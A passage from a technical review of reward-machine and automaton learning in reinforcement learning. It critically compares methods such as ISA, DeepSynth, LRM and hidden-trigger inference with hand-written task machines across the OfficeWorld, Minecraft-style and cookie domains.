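| cloth | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
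| rope | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| shears | 5 | 2 | 3.3 | 16.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| bridge | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| gold | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | 30.6 | 60.7 | 0 |
| bed | 7 | 3 | 3.8 | 37.1 | 2,140 | 5 |
| axe | 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 46.6 | 2,990 | 4 |
| gem | 8 | 3 | 1.2 | 116.8 | 6,179 | 9 |

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues do not report how many states the learned automata had. Because the hand-written automata fall within all the limits, exact search guarantees that the learned ones had no more states than the second column gives.

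The thirteen tasks contain only eight different machines. Plank, stick, cloth and rope share one, as before. Shears requires iron and wood in either order and then the workbench, unlike the version that Toro Icarte and colleagues encoded. Its machine is therefore the same as the one for bridge, with a different final event. Bed and axe also share a machine, which requires two events in order and a third at any time, followed by a final event.

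ISA calls ILASP only after a counterexample, so the automaton in use when ILASP times out is already known to be wrong. Given the timeouts, at most 15 of 20 runs can have recovered the bed machine on any of the three strictest grades, with limits of 16 for axe and 11 for gem. These limits also depend on how the agent explores. With another version of the same learning method, the axe task timed out 8 times and the bed task once.

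Learning slows mainly because ILASP has more candidate rules. With eight events and κ = 1, there are 17 for each ordered pair of states, one to create the edge and 16 to block it. This gives 102 candidate rules for the coffee automaton and 833 for the gem automaton, and any subset of them is a possible program. According to Law and colleagues, ILASP2, the version used in these experiments, scales poorly with both the number of candidate rules and the number of examples.

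The conference paper reports ten runs per office task on 100 random grids. ISA stored an average of 6.6 traces for coffee, 34.5 for coffee and mail, and 32.5 for visiting A, B, C and D. ILASP took 0.5, 43.3 and 63.0 seconds on these tasks, respectively.

### What the goal traces imply

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues observe that ISA stores about as many goal traces as there are routes to success. This makes sense because the agent usually exposes a missing route by succeeding that way without the automaton reaching uA. The gem task is an exception. It has three routes, since the agent can collect the iron before the wood, between the wood and the workbench, or after the workbench, but ISA stored only 1.2 goal traces on average.

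Eleven runs finished, so the average corresponds to 13 goal traces in total, and at least nine runs had just one. The sizes of their automata can be bounded as follows:

1. Suppose the single goal trace contains wood, workbench, iron, toolshed and axe in that order. A chain of six states that advances on each of these events in turn accepts it.
2. Any trace that completes this chain also completes the real task. The chain therefore accepts no incomplete trace, however many ISA has stored.
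3. The same holds for the other two orders, so six states are always enough for one goal trace.
4. ISA adds a state only when no smaller automaton fits, so it cannot have gone beyond six.

The hand-written automaton has eight states, and at least nine of the eleven finished runs must have ended with an automaton that has at least two states fewer. The paper does not state this, but it follows from the reported average and the way ISA searches.

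An automaton with at most six states cannot track all three routes, so on the actual grids the agent can earn the reward by some route that the automaton does not register correctly. Such an automaton is not equivalent to the designer's machine even on attainable sequences. At most two of the 20 gem runs can have produced an automaton that is equivalent on those sequences.

The agent's own behaviour probably explains why it found no counterexample. In the version that produced these figures, the agent chooses an edge of the automaton and heads for the event on that edge, so once the automaton contains a single order, the agent keeps following it. To expose the error, it would have to complete all five steps of the task in another order by accident, within 250 time steps on a large grid.

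Most other craft tasks have at least as many goal traces as routes. This is consistent with recovery but does not prove it, because two goal traces may show the same route.

In OfficeWorld, the learned automaton depends on the maps. Events in the coffee and mail task can coincide in several ways, which creates up to six routes. ISA stored 3.9 goal traces on one set of 50 grids and 5.3 on another. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report that the final automata differed slightly depending on which events shared a cell.

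In the coffee task, the first ten grids of one set contain no cell with both coffee and office. An automaton learned from these grids does not need the direct edge from u0 to uA. Without that edge, it can be correct on all ten grids and still fail on a grid that has such a cell.

### Agents that had the automaton from the start

The papers' main evidence is a comparison between agents that learn the automaton and agents that receive the hand-written one. In the journal paper, agents use the automaton with either QRM or a hierarchical method. QRM keeps a table of action values for each automaton state, as in JIRP. The hierarchical method learns a separate policy for reaching the event on each edge, and a controller chooses between these policies.

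In the office tasks, agents that learned the automaton ended with rewards similar to those of agents given a hand-written one. The learners were sometimes slower, most clearly in the task of visiting A, B, C and D, where ISA relearned the automaton several times before it stabilized. The craft results were also close, except for bed, axe and gem, where the learners' averages were lower because runs that timed out counted as zero reward throughout. Runs that finished had reward curves similar to those of agents with the hand-written automaton.

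The reward curves are not enough to support the conclusion of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues that "the learned automata properly represent the subgoal structure of the tasks". The curves show total reward per episode, which is 1 for any success, however long the route. An agent that always collects the gem materials in one order can therefore score as well as one that picks the shortest order on each grid. The comparison is good evidence that the automata helped agents reach the goal, but it could not have revealed the missing gem states.

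Checking the automata's structure directly would have been easy. The journal paper numbers the states in a fixed order, outwards from u0, so that ILASP does not consider the same automaton under different state names. Two automata with identical edges and conditions therefore have identical descriptions, and a program could compare them line by line, allowing only for conditions that are written differently but mean the same.

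### What the restrictions changed

The journal paper varies the restrictions one at a time on the three office tasks. The table gives learning times in seconds.

| Setting | Coffee | Coffee and mail | Visit A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.4 | 18.9 | 163 |
| only the relevant events | 0.3 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| cycles allowed | 0.5 | 775 | 1,962 |
| κ = 2 | 1.0 | 2,253 (5 of 20 runs timed out) | 19 of 20 runs timed out |
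| no trace compression | 1.5 | 9,315 | all runs timed out |
| no fixed numbering of states | 0.5 | 277 | 1,070 |

Restricting the events also reduced the number of stored traces, from 29.0 to 16.1 for coffee and mail and from 54.9 to 30.9 for the visit task. Allowing cycles raised the number for the visit task to 81.0, since ISA then had to rule out solutions with loops.

For these tasks, the restrictions mainly saved time. They also act as hints, because the designer's machines have no cycles, need only one edge between any two states and never use a purely negative condition. The results therefore show how ISA performs when someone already knows these properties of the designer's machines.

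In two further tasks, the hint that the automaton has no cycles is wrong. Stepping on a decoration makes the agent drop its coffee, and it has to go back for more, so a designer would draw an edge from "carrying coffee" back to the start. With cycles allowed, ISA learned an automaton for the coffee task in 0.6 seconds on average. With cycles forbidden, it found one in only 10 of 20 runs on that task, and in 2 of 20 on the task that also involved mail.

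Even those successes were limited, because an automaton without cycles needs new states each time the agent picks up and drops the coffee. Its size therefore depends on the largest number of drops in any stored trace. After enough further drops, it must stop changing state, so it cannot distinguish an agent with coffee from one without and gets the next visit to the office wrong.

### Missed stages that more exploration cannot reveal

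Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also describe two cases in which ISA misses a stage however long the agent explores. In the first, an office grid works like the earlier corridor example, so ISA learns an automaton that requires reaching the office but not getting coffee. Training on many random grids reduces this risk, because on some of them the agent can reach the office without getting coffee.

In the second case, the events include a signal g that is true only when the agent has just completed the task. An automaton with a single edge, from u0 to uA on g, fits every trace that can occur, so it is equivalent on attainable sequences to a designer's machine with the coffee stage. However, it does not record whether the agent has collected coffee. The rule that equivalence on attainable sequences is enough for an optimal policy assumes that the agent's observed state determines the labels.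 Here the agent observes only its position, while g also depends on whether it has collected coffee.

ILASP could reject the one-edge automaton if it were given impossible traces, such as one where g appears on its own, as negative examples. It accepts such examples, but the agent would first need to learn what is impossible in its environment. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) warns that the same problem affects all methods that learn minimal machines only from observable traces when some events depend on earlier ones.

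## DeepSynth in Minecraft: learned automata larger than the task

JIRP and ISA both use unrewarded experience to rule out machines. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) learns an automaton without such evidence, using only label sequences that occurred. The paper tests the method on seven Minecraft-style tasks and, unusually for this literature, reports the size of each learned automaton next to the size the task needs.

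DeepSynth's learned automaton is the same size as the designer's machine on two of the seven Minecraft tasks and larger on the other five. An exact minimal learner that fits rewards can never return a machine larger than the designer's. DeepSynth also searches for the smallest automaton, but among different candidates.

### Positive traces and the compliance check

The automaton learner inside DeepSynth comes from Jeppu, Melham and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces*, who built it to summarise logs of hardware and software, such as a USB controller or the thread scheduler in Linux. Every trace in such a log is positive, meaning that it shows something the system can do. No trace shows what the system cannot do. The learner works as follows:

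1. It slides a window of w consecutive labels along the traces and keeps each distinct window once.
2. Starting with N = 1, it asks a solver for an automaton with N states that contains every window as a path. No state may have two edges with the same label.
3. It lists all label sequences of length l that the automaton allows. If one of them never occurred in the traces, the learner forbids it and searches again. This is the compliance check.
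4. If no automaton with N states remains, it raises N by one.
5. It checks that the automaton accepts every full trace from the initial state. If not, it adds the shortest rejected beginning of a trace as a new constraint and repeats the search.

DeepSynth uses w = 3 and l = 2. The window length w mainly affects speed, and Jeppu and colleagues got the same automaton with other, randomly chosen lengths. The value of l matters much more because it controls the compliance check, which substitutes for the missing negative examples. Without the check, the search would always stop at N = 1, since a single state with a loop for every label accepts every trace.

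In *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a longer journal version, Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues state that the learned automata are guaranteed to be correct, meaning that each automaton accepts all the input traces. The useless one-state automaton also accepts them all, so the guarantee does not establish that the learner has found the designer's machine.

### How raising l adds states

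Suppose the task is to collect wood and then visit the smith table. The designer's automaton needs three states: no wood yet, wood collected, and done. While exploring, the agent visits wood, iron, wood again and then the smith table, and receives the reward. The table below shows what the learner builds from this single invented trace, leaving out empty labels.

| l | States | Edges | What else the automaton accepts |
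|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a loop for each of the three events | the events in any order, any number of times |
| 2 | 3 | A to B on wood; B to A on iron; B to C on smith table | "wood, smith table", and longer runs that alternate wood and iron |
| 3 | 5 | a chain: wood, iron, wood, smith table | only the beginnings of the trace |

With l = 2, the trace contains the pairs "wood, iron", "iron, wood" and "wood, smith table". A one-state automaton also allows "wood, wood", so the check rejects it. The state after wood must permit iron and the smith table but not wood, so it must differ from the start state. Nothing follows the smith table, so the state after it must be a dead end, different from the other two. Iron can lead back to the start state, so the minimum is three states.

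With l = 3, that loop fails because it allows "iron, wood, iron", which the agent never did. The learner now has to separate the first wood from the second, and the smallest remaining automaton is a chain of five states.

Neither result is the designer's machine. The five-state chain requires the iron and the second piece of wood, which the task does not. The three-state automaton has the right number of states but the wrong edges. An agent that visits wood, iron and then the smith table has completed the task, but in this automaton the iron leads back to state A, which has no edge for the smith table.

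The example also shows how a "smallest" automaton can be too big. The size limit for exact minimal learners assumes that the designer's machine is among the candidates. Here the compliance check rejects that machine because it ignores irrelevant events and so allows sequences the agent never produced, such as "iron, iron" and "grass, iron". The learned automaton instead models the order in which events occurred during exploration, and that order can take more states to describe than the reward does.

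### Seven tasks, three machines

The Minecraft-style grid has 100 cells, a river that blocks movement, and six kinds of labelled object: wood, grass, iron, gold, a craft table and a smith table. Hasanbeig and colleagues took the tasks from the crafting world of Andreas and colleagues, but each task here has one fixed order of events, with any other events allowed in between.

In the table, "states needed" is the size of the automaton that follows from the true sequence of events, and "states learned" is the size of the one DeepSynth produced. The product is the number of combinations of grid cell and automaton state. The last column, which is not in the paper's table, lists events that appear on edges of the printed automaton but not in the task description.

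| Task | Events in order | States needed | States learned | Product | Irrelevant events on edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wood, craft table | 3 | 6 | 600 | grass, iron, smith table |
| 2 | grass, craft table | 3 | 6 | 600 | wood, iron, smith table |
| 3 | wood, grass, iron, craft table | 5 | 5 | 500 | none |
| 4 | wood, smith table | 3 | 3 | 300 | none |
| 5 | grass, smith table | 3 | 6 | 600 | wood, iron, craft table |
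| 6 | iron, wood, smith table | 4 | 5 | 500 | grass |
| 7 | wood, iron, craft table, gold | 5 | 7 | 800 | grass, smith table |

The product for task 7 should be 100 cells times 7 states, or 700. The printed automaton for task 7 does have seven states, and the product equals cells times states for every other benchmark in the paper with a finite grid, so the 800 is probably an error. The journal version repeats the 800 and all the state counts.

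The seven tasks contain only three different machines. Tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5 all require one event and then another, but DeepSynth returned six states for three of them and three states for the fourth. Tasks 3 and 7 both require four events in order, but their automata have five and seven states. The learned size must therefore depend on the traces and not only on the task. The last column supports this, since all five oversized automata have edges for irrelevant events, and the two that match have none.

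Hasanbeig and colleagues give essentially this explanation in the journal version. The agent has no prior knowledge of the task, so it treats every label it encountered before the reward as necessary.

In a six-task version of the experiment, Hasanbeig and colleagues list the two shortest routes to success in the automaton learned for task 1: "grass, wood, craft table" and "iron, wood, craft table". The task requires only wood and then the craft table, so the learned automaton has an extra stage. If the map lets an agent reach the wood and then the craft table without touching anything else, the designer's machine gives the reward but the learned automaton does not reach its final state. In that case, the two are not equivalent even on attainable sequences. The shortest routes for task 5 also contain redundant events. For tasks 2, 6 and 7, the learned automaton's larger size means that its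 structure differs from that of the designer's machine, but the two may still be equivalent because extra states can be harmless duplicates.

### More exploration does not help

More experience can only bring JIRP's learned machine closer to the designer's, at least in the exact version, but this is not true of DeepSynth. Six labels form 36 ordered pairs. Once all 36 have occurred in the traces, the check with l = 2 excludes nothing, and a learner that started from scratch would return a single state. The learned automaton can therefore be too specific after short exploration and too permissive after very long exploration.

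In practice, DeepSynth extends its existing automaton so that the new one accepts everything the old one did. This lets it keep the neural networks it has already trained, one for each automaton state. It also prevents a sudden collapse to one state, but it weakens minimality further, because the final automaton is the smallest extension of earlier ones, and a smaller automaton might fit all the traces taken together.

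### Equal size and equal structure

DeepSynth appears to recover the designer's automata for tasks 3 and 4. The printed automaton for task 4 is a chain with one edge for wood and one for the smith table, and the one for task 3 is a chain through its four events. Whether they match the designer's automata depends on what a missing edge means.

Hasanbeig and colleagues give "grass, wood, iron, smith table" as a sequence that earns the reward for task 4, but the printed automaton has no edge for grass or iron. If a missing edge is a dead end, as in the definition Jeppu and colleagues use, the automaton rejects this sequence. If a missing edge means "stay in the current state", as in ISA, both chains have the same structure as the smallest automaton for their task. The score on the strictest grade is therefore zero out of seven under the first convention and two out of seven under the second.

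The dead-end definition also explains why these two sizes agree. The learner guarantees that the automaton accepts every input trace, and the task 4 chain accepts only "wood, smith table" and its prefixes, so the traces it was learned from cannot have contained any detour. DeepSynth seems to have found three states because the agent happened to do the task directly, and a single visit to grass on the way would have changed the result. Whether the agent takes a direct route could easily differ between runs, but the paper reports one automaton per task and no repetitions for the state counts.

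Hasanbeig and colleagues list 16 benchmarks outside Minecraft, and on 15 of them the learned automaton has as many states as the task's automaton. These 15 include grids on which the agent has to visit four regions in order. Both automata have five states there, but the learned one has nine edges labelled with regions, while a chain through four regions needs only four. The automata therefore differ unless the other five edges lead back to the state they start from.

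### What the agents' success adds

DeepSynth's agents converged on all seven tasks within 20 to 70 episodes, and the paper reports that the maximum probability of earning the reward from the starting cell is 1. At first sight, this strongly supports the loosest grade, because the agents converged even though five of the automata are clearly not the designer's.

A deep Q-network, a standard neural-network learner used here without an automaton, also converged on tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5, within 35 to 50 episodes, which weakens that support. An agent can apparently solve the two-event tasks on this map without an automaton as memory, so success on them is little evidence of the automaton's quality. The network timed out on tasks 3, 6 and 7. Tasks 6 and 7 are the informative cases because the agent needed an automaton there, and an oversized one was enough.

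Surplus states do limited harm because the reward comes from the environment, not the automaton, and the agent learns from experience which paths through the automaton lead to it. For task 1, the networks for only three of the six states settled during training. The networks on other paths "remained unstable", which did not matter because the agent no longer visited those states. As with ISA, though, success does not show that the agent took the shortest route.

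DeepSynth gives the agent a small bonus the first time it enters each automaton state in an episode, so the extra states encourage exploration. This matters most in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent must cross a room full of ladders and ropes before it receives any reward. The task needs six states, and the learned automaton has seven. The extra state records the left ladder, which the paper's description of the necessary steps omits. Without the bonus, the agent never reached the key.

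Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that learners such as JIRP are poorly suited to hard exploration problems, because a machine that explains only the rewards need not record the unrewarded steps before the first one. That is a fair point about exploration, but it also means that DeepSynth's state counts measure how well it recovers a machine it was not designed to recover.

### State merging and tabu search

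Hasanbeig and colleagues also ran MINT, a tool that merges states in a tree of traces, on the same seven tasks. MINT was faster, but its automata were either very large or far too general, depending on the settings. The paper gives sizes for two tasks.

| Task | States needed | DeepSynth | MINT, best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 49 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

In the six-task version, the shortest route through MINT's automaton for task 6 is "grass, smith table", although the task requires iron, wood and the smith table. A large automaton can therefore miss stages. MINT had only positive traces, whereas the variant of RPNI in JIRP, which also merges states, can reject a merge that contradicts an observed reward. MINT's poor results here are therefore not evidence against state merging in general. Jeppu and colleagues found a similar gap in size on their own logs. For a program that counts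 up to 128 and back down, MINT returned 377 states in 12 seconds, while their learner returned four in 99 seconds.

The other comparison is with tabu search, a local search that Toro Icarte and colleagues used to learn reward machines for tasks with hidden state. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that a SAT solver, unlike a local search, covers the whole space of candidates. They timed both methods on traces from three small domains. The running time of tabu search grew steadily with the length of the traces, while their own learner's running time levelled off at a much lower value because later traces contained nothing new. A complete search guarantees the smallest automaton under the given constraints, but it doesn't bring the result closer to the designer's machine here, because the constraints exclude that machine.

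The journal version adds a caveat that the two kinds of machine serve different functions, and shows the learned automata for the three domains. In one domain, the agent presses a button and then looks for a cookie that appears in one of two rooms. The traces for this test included rewards as well as labels. The "perfect" reward machine from Toro Icarte and colleagues has four states, and the learned automaton has eight. Hasanbeig and colleagues write that the learned automaton "accurately captures this behaviour" and support this by tracing its paths for the button and for each room. They do not test whether the two machines agree on other sequences.

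## Stages that the reward does not reveal: partially observable rooms

In most office and craft tasks, a machine that misses a stage predicts some reward incorrectly, so an agent that explores enough can find a counterexample. But when part of the environment is hidden, a machine can lack memory that the agent needs and still predict every reward correctly, so no counterexample exists.

### Three machines for one reward

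In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues used the cookie domain to show the problem. Three rooms open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only what is in the room it occupies. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1, and the agent can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random.

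The labelling function detects seven events: being in each of the four areas, being in the same room as a cookie, pressing the button and eating a cookie. The group drew three machines for the task.

| Machine | States | What the states record | Supports an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "naive" | 1 | nothing | no |
| "optimal" | 3 | no cookie; button pressed; button pressed and blue room found empty | yes |
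| "perfect" | 4 | no cookie; cookie in an unknown room; cookie in green; cookie in blue | yes |

All three machines give a reward of 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise, so they are equivalent on attainable sequences. An exact minimal learner therefore returns the one-state machine, however long the agent explores. This is correct by the standard of the earlier benchmarks, since a designer who only wanted to generate the rewards would need just one state. But an agent with this machine can't tell in the hallway whether it has already pressed the button. As with the task-completion signal in ISA, predicting every reward correctly is not enough when the agent can't see the whole state, so the four-state machine is the more useful standard of comparison.

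By that standard, the three-state machine misses a stage, because it has no state to record that the cookie must be in the blue room after the agent looks in the green room first and finds it empty. The omission is harmless because the agent can always look in the blue room first. Toro Icarte and colleagues considered searching directly for machines that support the best policy, but decided that this would require too much computation, since comparing two machines would mean computing an optimal policy for each.

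### What makes a machine perfect

They chose a stricter goal that is easier to test. Let oₜ, aₜ and rₜ be the observation, action and reward at step t, and let xₜ be the state of the machine. The machine is *perfect* for an environment if, for every history that any policy can produce,

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ).

With the four-state cookie machine, once the agent knows its current observation and the machine state, the rest of its history does not help it predict what comes next. The three-state machine does not meet this condition, because the observation and machine state are not enough to predict what the agent will find in the blue room after an empty green one.

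The group proved that any policy that is optimal given the observation and the state of a perfect machine is optimal for the whole problem. They also proved that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states and the labels are detailed enough. A belief state gives the probability of each hidden situation given everything the agent has seen. They proved this second result by building a machine with one state for each belief state.

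A learner can find a perfect machine that differs in structure from the hand-written one, because splitting a state of a perfect machine into two copies leaves the machine perfect.

### The LRM objective on two short traces

The group's learning method, LRM (learned reward machine), deliberately gives up the search for the smallest machine that predicts the rewards. It accepts any machine with up to a fixed number of states and looks for the one that best narrows down the next label. For a machine state u and a label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of all labels that directly followed σ in the traces while the machine was in u. LRM then solves

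minimise Σᵢ Σₜ log |N(xᵢₜ, σᵢₜ)|,

where i runs over the traces and t over the steps of each trace. A step costs nothing if only one label ever followed in that situation, and log 5 if five different labels did. The objective does not include the rewards at all. LRM fills them in afterwards by averaging the rewards observed for each state and label.

The two traces below, with repeated labels removed, show how the objective detects a missed stage. The first follows an example in *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), which extended the method, and the second is an invented mirror image of the first.

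1. Hallway, orange, button press, orange, hallway, empty blue room, hallway, cookie in green.
2. Hallway, orange, button press, orange, hallway, empty green room, hallway, cookie in blue.

| Machine | Situations with more than one possible next label | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 state | hallway: 5 next labels, 6 occurrences; orange: 2 next labels, 4 occurrences | 6 log 5 + 4 log 2 ≈ 12.4 |
| 3 states | hallway after the press, blue not yet checked: 3 next labels, 3 occurrences | 3 log 3 ≈ 3.3 |
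| 4 states | hallway after the press, neither room checked: 2 next labels, 2 occurrences | 2 log 2 ≈ 1.4 |

The three-state machine incurs an extra penalty in the second trace because it is in the same state before and after the agent finds the green room empty. The four-state machine is penalized only for uncertainty about which room the agent will check first. No machine can avoid that penalty on these traces, since they are identical up to that choice. All three machines predict the rewards equally well, so they differ only in how well they predict the labels.

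Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that any perfect machine within the state limit minimises the objective, given unlimited traces from an agent that keeps trying every action. They did not prove the converse, that every machine that minimises the objective is perfect.

### Four solvers on 120 instances

Finding the best machine is a hard search problem, so Toro Icarte and colleagues compared four ways of solving it. Mixed integer linear programming (MILP) and constraint programming (CP) are exact methods that can prove a solution optimal given enough time. Local search and tabu search start from a random machine and repeatedly make the single transition change that lowers the objective value most. Local search restarts from a new random machine when no change helps, while tabu search keeps moving and avoids machines it has recently visited.

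The test had 120 instances, one for each combination of three domains, four amounts of data, five training sets per amount, and a limit of five or ten states. Each solver had ten minutes per instance. The table shows how often each solver found the best machine, with ties counted for every solver involved.

| Steps of experience | Instances | MILP | CP | Local search | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
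| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 8 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 8 |
| all | 120 | 38 | 60 | 85 | 28 |

The exact solvers perform best only on small data sets. An agent in the main experiments collects 200,000 steps before it learns its first machine, and at that scale only local search and tabu search are practical. Neither method proves that its machines are optimal, so the theorem about perfect machines does not directly apply to them.

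The costs also give indirect evidence about machine size. In the cookie domain, raising the limit from five states to ten cut the best average cost by 48% with 1,000 steps of data, but by only about 0.003% with a million. Five states are enough for the perfect machine, so the extra ones mainly fit chance patterns in short traces. In the two-keys domain, where the hand-written perfect machine has seven states, the higher limit still cut the cost by about 4% at a million steps. The objective therefore seems to favour roughly the right amount of memory when data are plentiful, although it never penalises surplus states.

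### What the agents achieved and what nobody matched

The other two domains use the same three rooms and hallway. In the symbol domain, the orange room shows one of three symbols and sometimes an arrow. The agent must go to that symbol in the room the arrow indicates, or in either room if there is no arrow. It receives 1 for the right symbol and −1 for a wrong one. Here the reward does reveal what the agent must remember, because predicting the reward requires knowing the instruction. Three symbols and three arrow conditions make nine instructions, so a machine with a starting state and one state per instruction exactly reaches a limit of ten states.

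In the two-keys domain, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching coffee behind two locked doors. Each door needs a different key, the agent can carry only one key at a time, and the keys start in random places in the two side rooms. A single state again predicts the reward, since the agent is rewarded only for reaching the coffee. The perfect machine also has to track where the keys are. For example, if the agent finds exactly one key in a room, the other must be in the opposite room.

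Toro Icarte and colleagues ran LRM 30 times per domain, limited the reward machines to ten states, and combined LRM with two policy learners. LRM+DDQN trains one neural network on the observation and the machine state together. LRM+DQRM uses a neural-network version of QRM.

| Domain | Result |
|---|---|
| cookie | optimal policy |
| symbol | close to optimal |
| two keys | considerably better policies with LRM+DQRM than with LRM+DDQN |

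These results describe the median run. The baselines were one network that received the last ten observations and three learners with recurrent memory. All of them beat random behaviour but made little progress, even though the plots showed the best of each baseline's runs at every point. LRM+DQRM was less stable than LRM+DDQN when the machines came from tabu search, probably because LRM+DQRM depends more on the machine's structure.

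The 2021 experiments measured only the objective and the reward, but an earlier short paper came closer to testing recovery. In *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues plotted the objective value of each machine that tabu search found against that of a hand-written perfect machine on the same traces. In most cases the learned machine's value was as good or better. They concluded that the search was finding perfect machines or exposing gaps in the training data.

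A lower cost than a perfect machine's is a sign of gaps in the traces, because no machine within the state limit can have a lower cost than a perfect one once the traces cover everything possible. An equal cost is more encouraging, but it does not establish that the learned machine is perfect. None of these papers compares states or transitions, or reports how many runs ended with a perfect machine. The optimal policies in the cookie domain don't establish that the learned machine was perfect either, since the three-state machine would also have produced them.

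### A hidden force that the objective misses

In one example from the 2021 paper, even the best LRM solution can omit a necessary state. An invisible force pulls the agent down, so when it tries to move up, it usually moves down. A button switches the force off or back on. The agent earns a reward for reaching a cookie, and the best plan is to press the button first. The labelling function detects only the button press and the cookie.

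A perfect machine needs two states, one for the force being on and one for it being off. But pressing the button changes only how likely the agent is to reach the cookie. The same labels remain possible in both cases, so N(u, σ) is eventually the same set whether or not the machine separates the two cases. The one-state and two-state machines therefore tie, and the solver may return either. Both machines also predict the reward correctly from the cookie label, so the reward can't be used to choose between them.

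Reviewers noticed this weakness in the first version. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one asked in what cases predicting which observations are possible would be a poor substitute for predicting their probabilities. Another saw a discrepancy between the definition of a perfect machine and the objective. Counting how often each label follows would separate the two states in this example, but would also make the learner more sensitive to chance variation in the traces.

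### When the reward does not teach the memory

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) name the general problem in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They call a reward *structurally sparse* if some machine reproduces the expected return of every policy without being perfect, or if no machine reproduces it at all. One of their examples is MysteryPath, a grid with an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent should remember where it went wrong. A machine with one non-final state that gives a reward of 1 at the goal reproduces every return but records nothing about the path.

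The experiments use neural networks with built-in memory instead of learned machines, but they isolate the effect of the reward. With a reward only at the goal, five types of network succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. When the agent also received 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet's success rate rose from 16% to 75% and GatedDeltaNet's from 17% to 67%. With an equally frequent reward for re-entering known cells, all five types stayed at 7% or below. Success therefore depends on whether the reward depends on the memory the task requires, not just on how often the reward arrives.

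Malegaonkar and colleagues also show that a machine can fail to be perfect for a less important reason than missing a stage of the task. In a task where the agent must recall an object at a distant junction, their machine stores the object but is still not perfect, because many corridor cells look identical and the machine does not track the agent's position.

### Hidden triggers in OfficeWorld

In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) study a different case, in which the agent sees its position but receives no events and no labelling function. Their learner looks for cases where the same move between the same cells earned different rewards, and infers that something earlier must explain the difference. An integer linear program then finds the fewest machine states that resolve all such conflicts. Among machines of that size, it picks the one with the fewest *hidden triggers*,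 the moves that change the machine's state.

They tested it on the four original OfficeWorld tasks, with ten trials each. The state counts below leave out terminal states, and the learned sizes, traces and times are averages.

| Task | States needed | States learned | Traces stored | Total solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| mail | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.6 |
| coffee and mail | 4 | 3.2 | 39 | 4,200 |
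| patrol A, B, C, D | 4 | 4 | 44 | 12,000 |

The agents performed optimally on all four tasks. The matching sizes for coffee and mail are weak evidence of recovery. The learner moves to two states after its first conflict, and an exact search never needs more than two on these tasks. The patrol result is more informative, since a learner that missed a stage would have stopped at two or three states.

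In the task with both coffee and mail, Hyde and Santos explain that the agent "occasionally" settled on one order of collection and so needed fewer states, but their average implies that this was common. No exact solution has more than four states or fewer than two, so an average of 3.2 over ten trials means that at least four trials missed a stage, or eight if none ended with only two states. As in ISA's gem task, a counterexample existed, but the agent didn't find it because it had stopped trying the other order.

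The agent came close to learning no machine in the coffee task. As in the corridor example, the shortest route to the office passed over the coffee, so the agent needed no memory and might never meet a conflict. Hyde and Santos doubled the rate of random actions to 20% until the first conflict appeared, and chose the plotted window of episodes to include it. The recovered machine therefore depended on exploration that the agent did not need for its reward.

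A learned machine the same size as the designer's may also have different triggers. The learner treats each cell separately, so on a map with two coffee cells it need not include the second until a trace requires it. The paper does not compare the learned triggers with the designer's events.

In a second domain, Breakfastworld, the search was much easier when the rewards revealed the stages. In one task, the agent cooks, eats and leaves, and each step has its own reward or penalty. Solving it took 4.4 seconds on average over ten trials. When Hyde and Santos kept the same machine but gave the total reward only at the end, solving took 1,103 seconds. A larger task that also involves washing up took 154 seconds with separate rewards, but with all the reward at the end, the learner found no stable solution within 100,000 seconds. In every version it solved, the learner found the correct number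 of states and an optimal policy.

### A second machine for the transitions

Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, still search for a minimal machine, but do so twice. In their example, the agent must fetch a key, enter a locked room to use the toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. It observes only which area it is in. The smallest reward machine has two states, one for before the agent uses the toilet and one for after. It has no state for the key because the agent cannot reach the toilet without it, so tracking the key would never change a reward prediction.

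Having the key does change what happens at the locked door, so Wu and colleagues add a *transition machine*, which reads the same labels as the reward machine but predicts the next observation instead of the reward. The agent chooses an action using its observation and the states of both machines. In the example, the transition machine's state records whether the agent has the key, which the reward machine's state does not. Their method adds this second objective to the reward objective, whereas LRM handles the same difficulty by replacing the reward objective.

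The method learns both machines by merging states, like the RPNI variant in JIRP. It is guaranteed to return the smallest correct machines if the traces cover every state and transition and distinguish every pair of different states. It also requires a deterministic environment, which rules out the cookie domain, where cookies appear at random and movement is unreliable.

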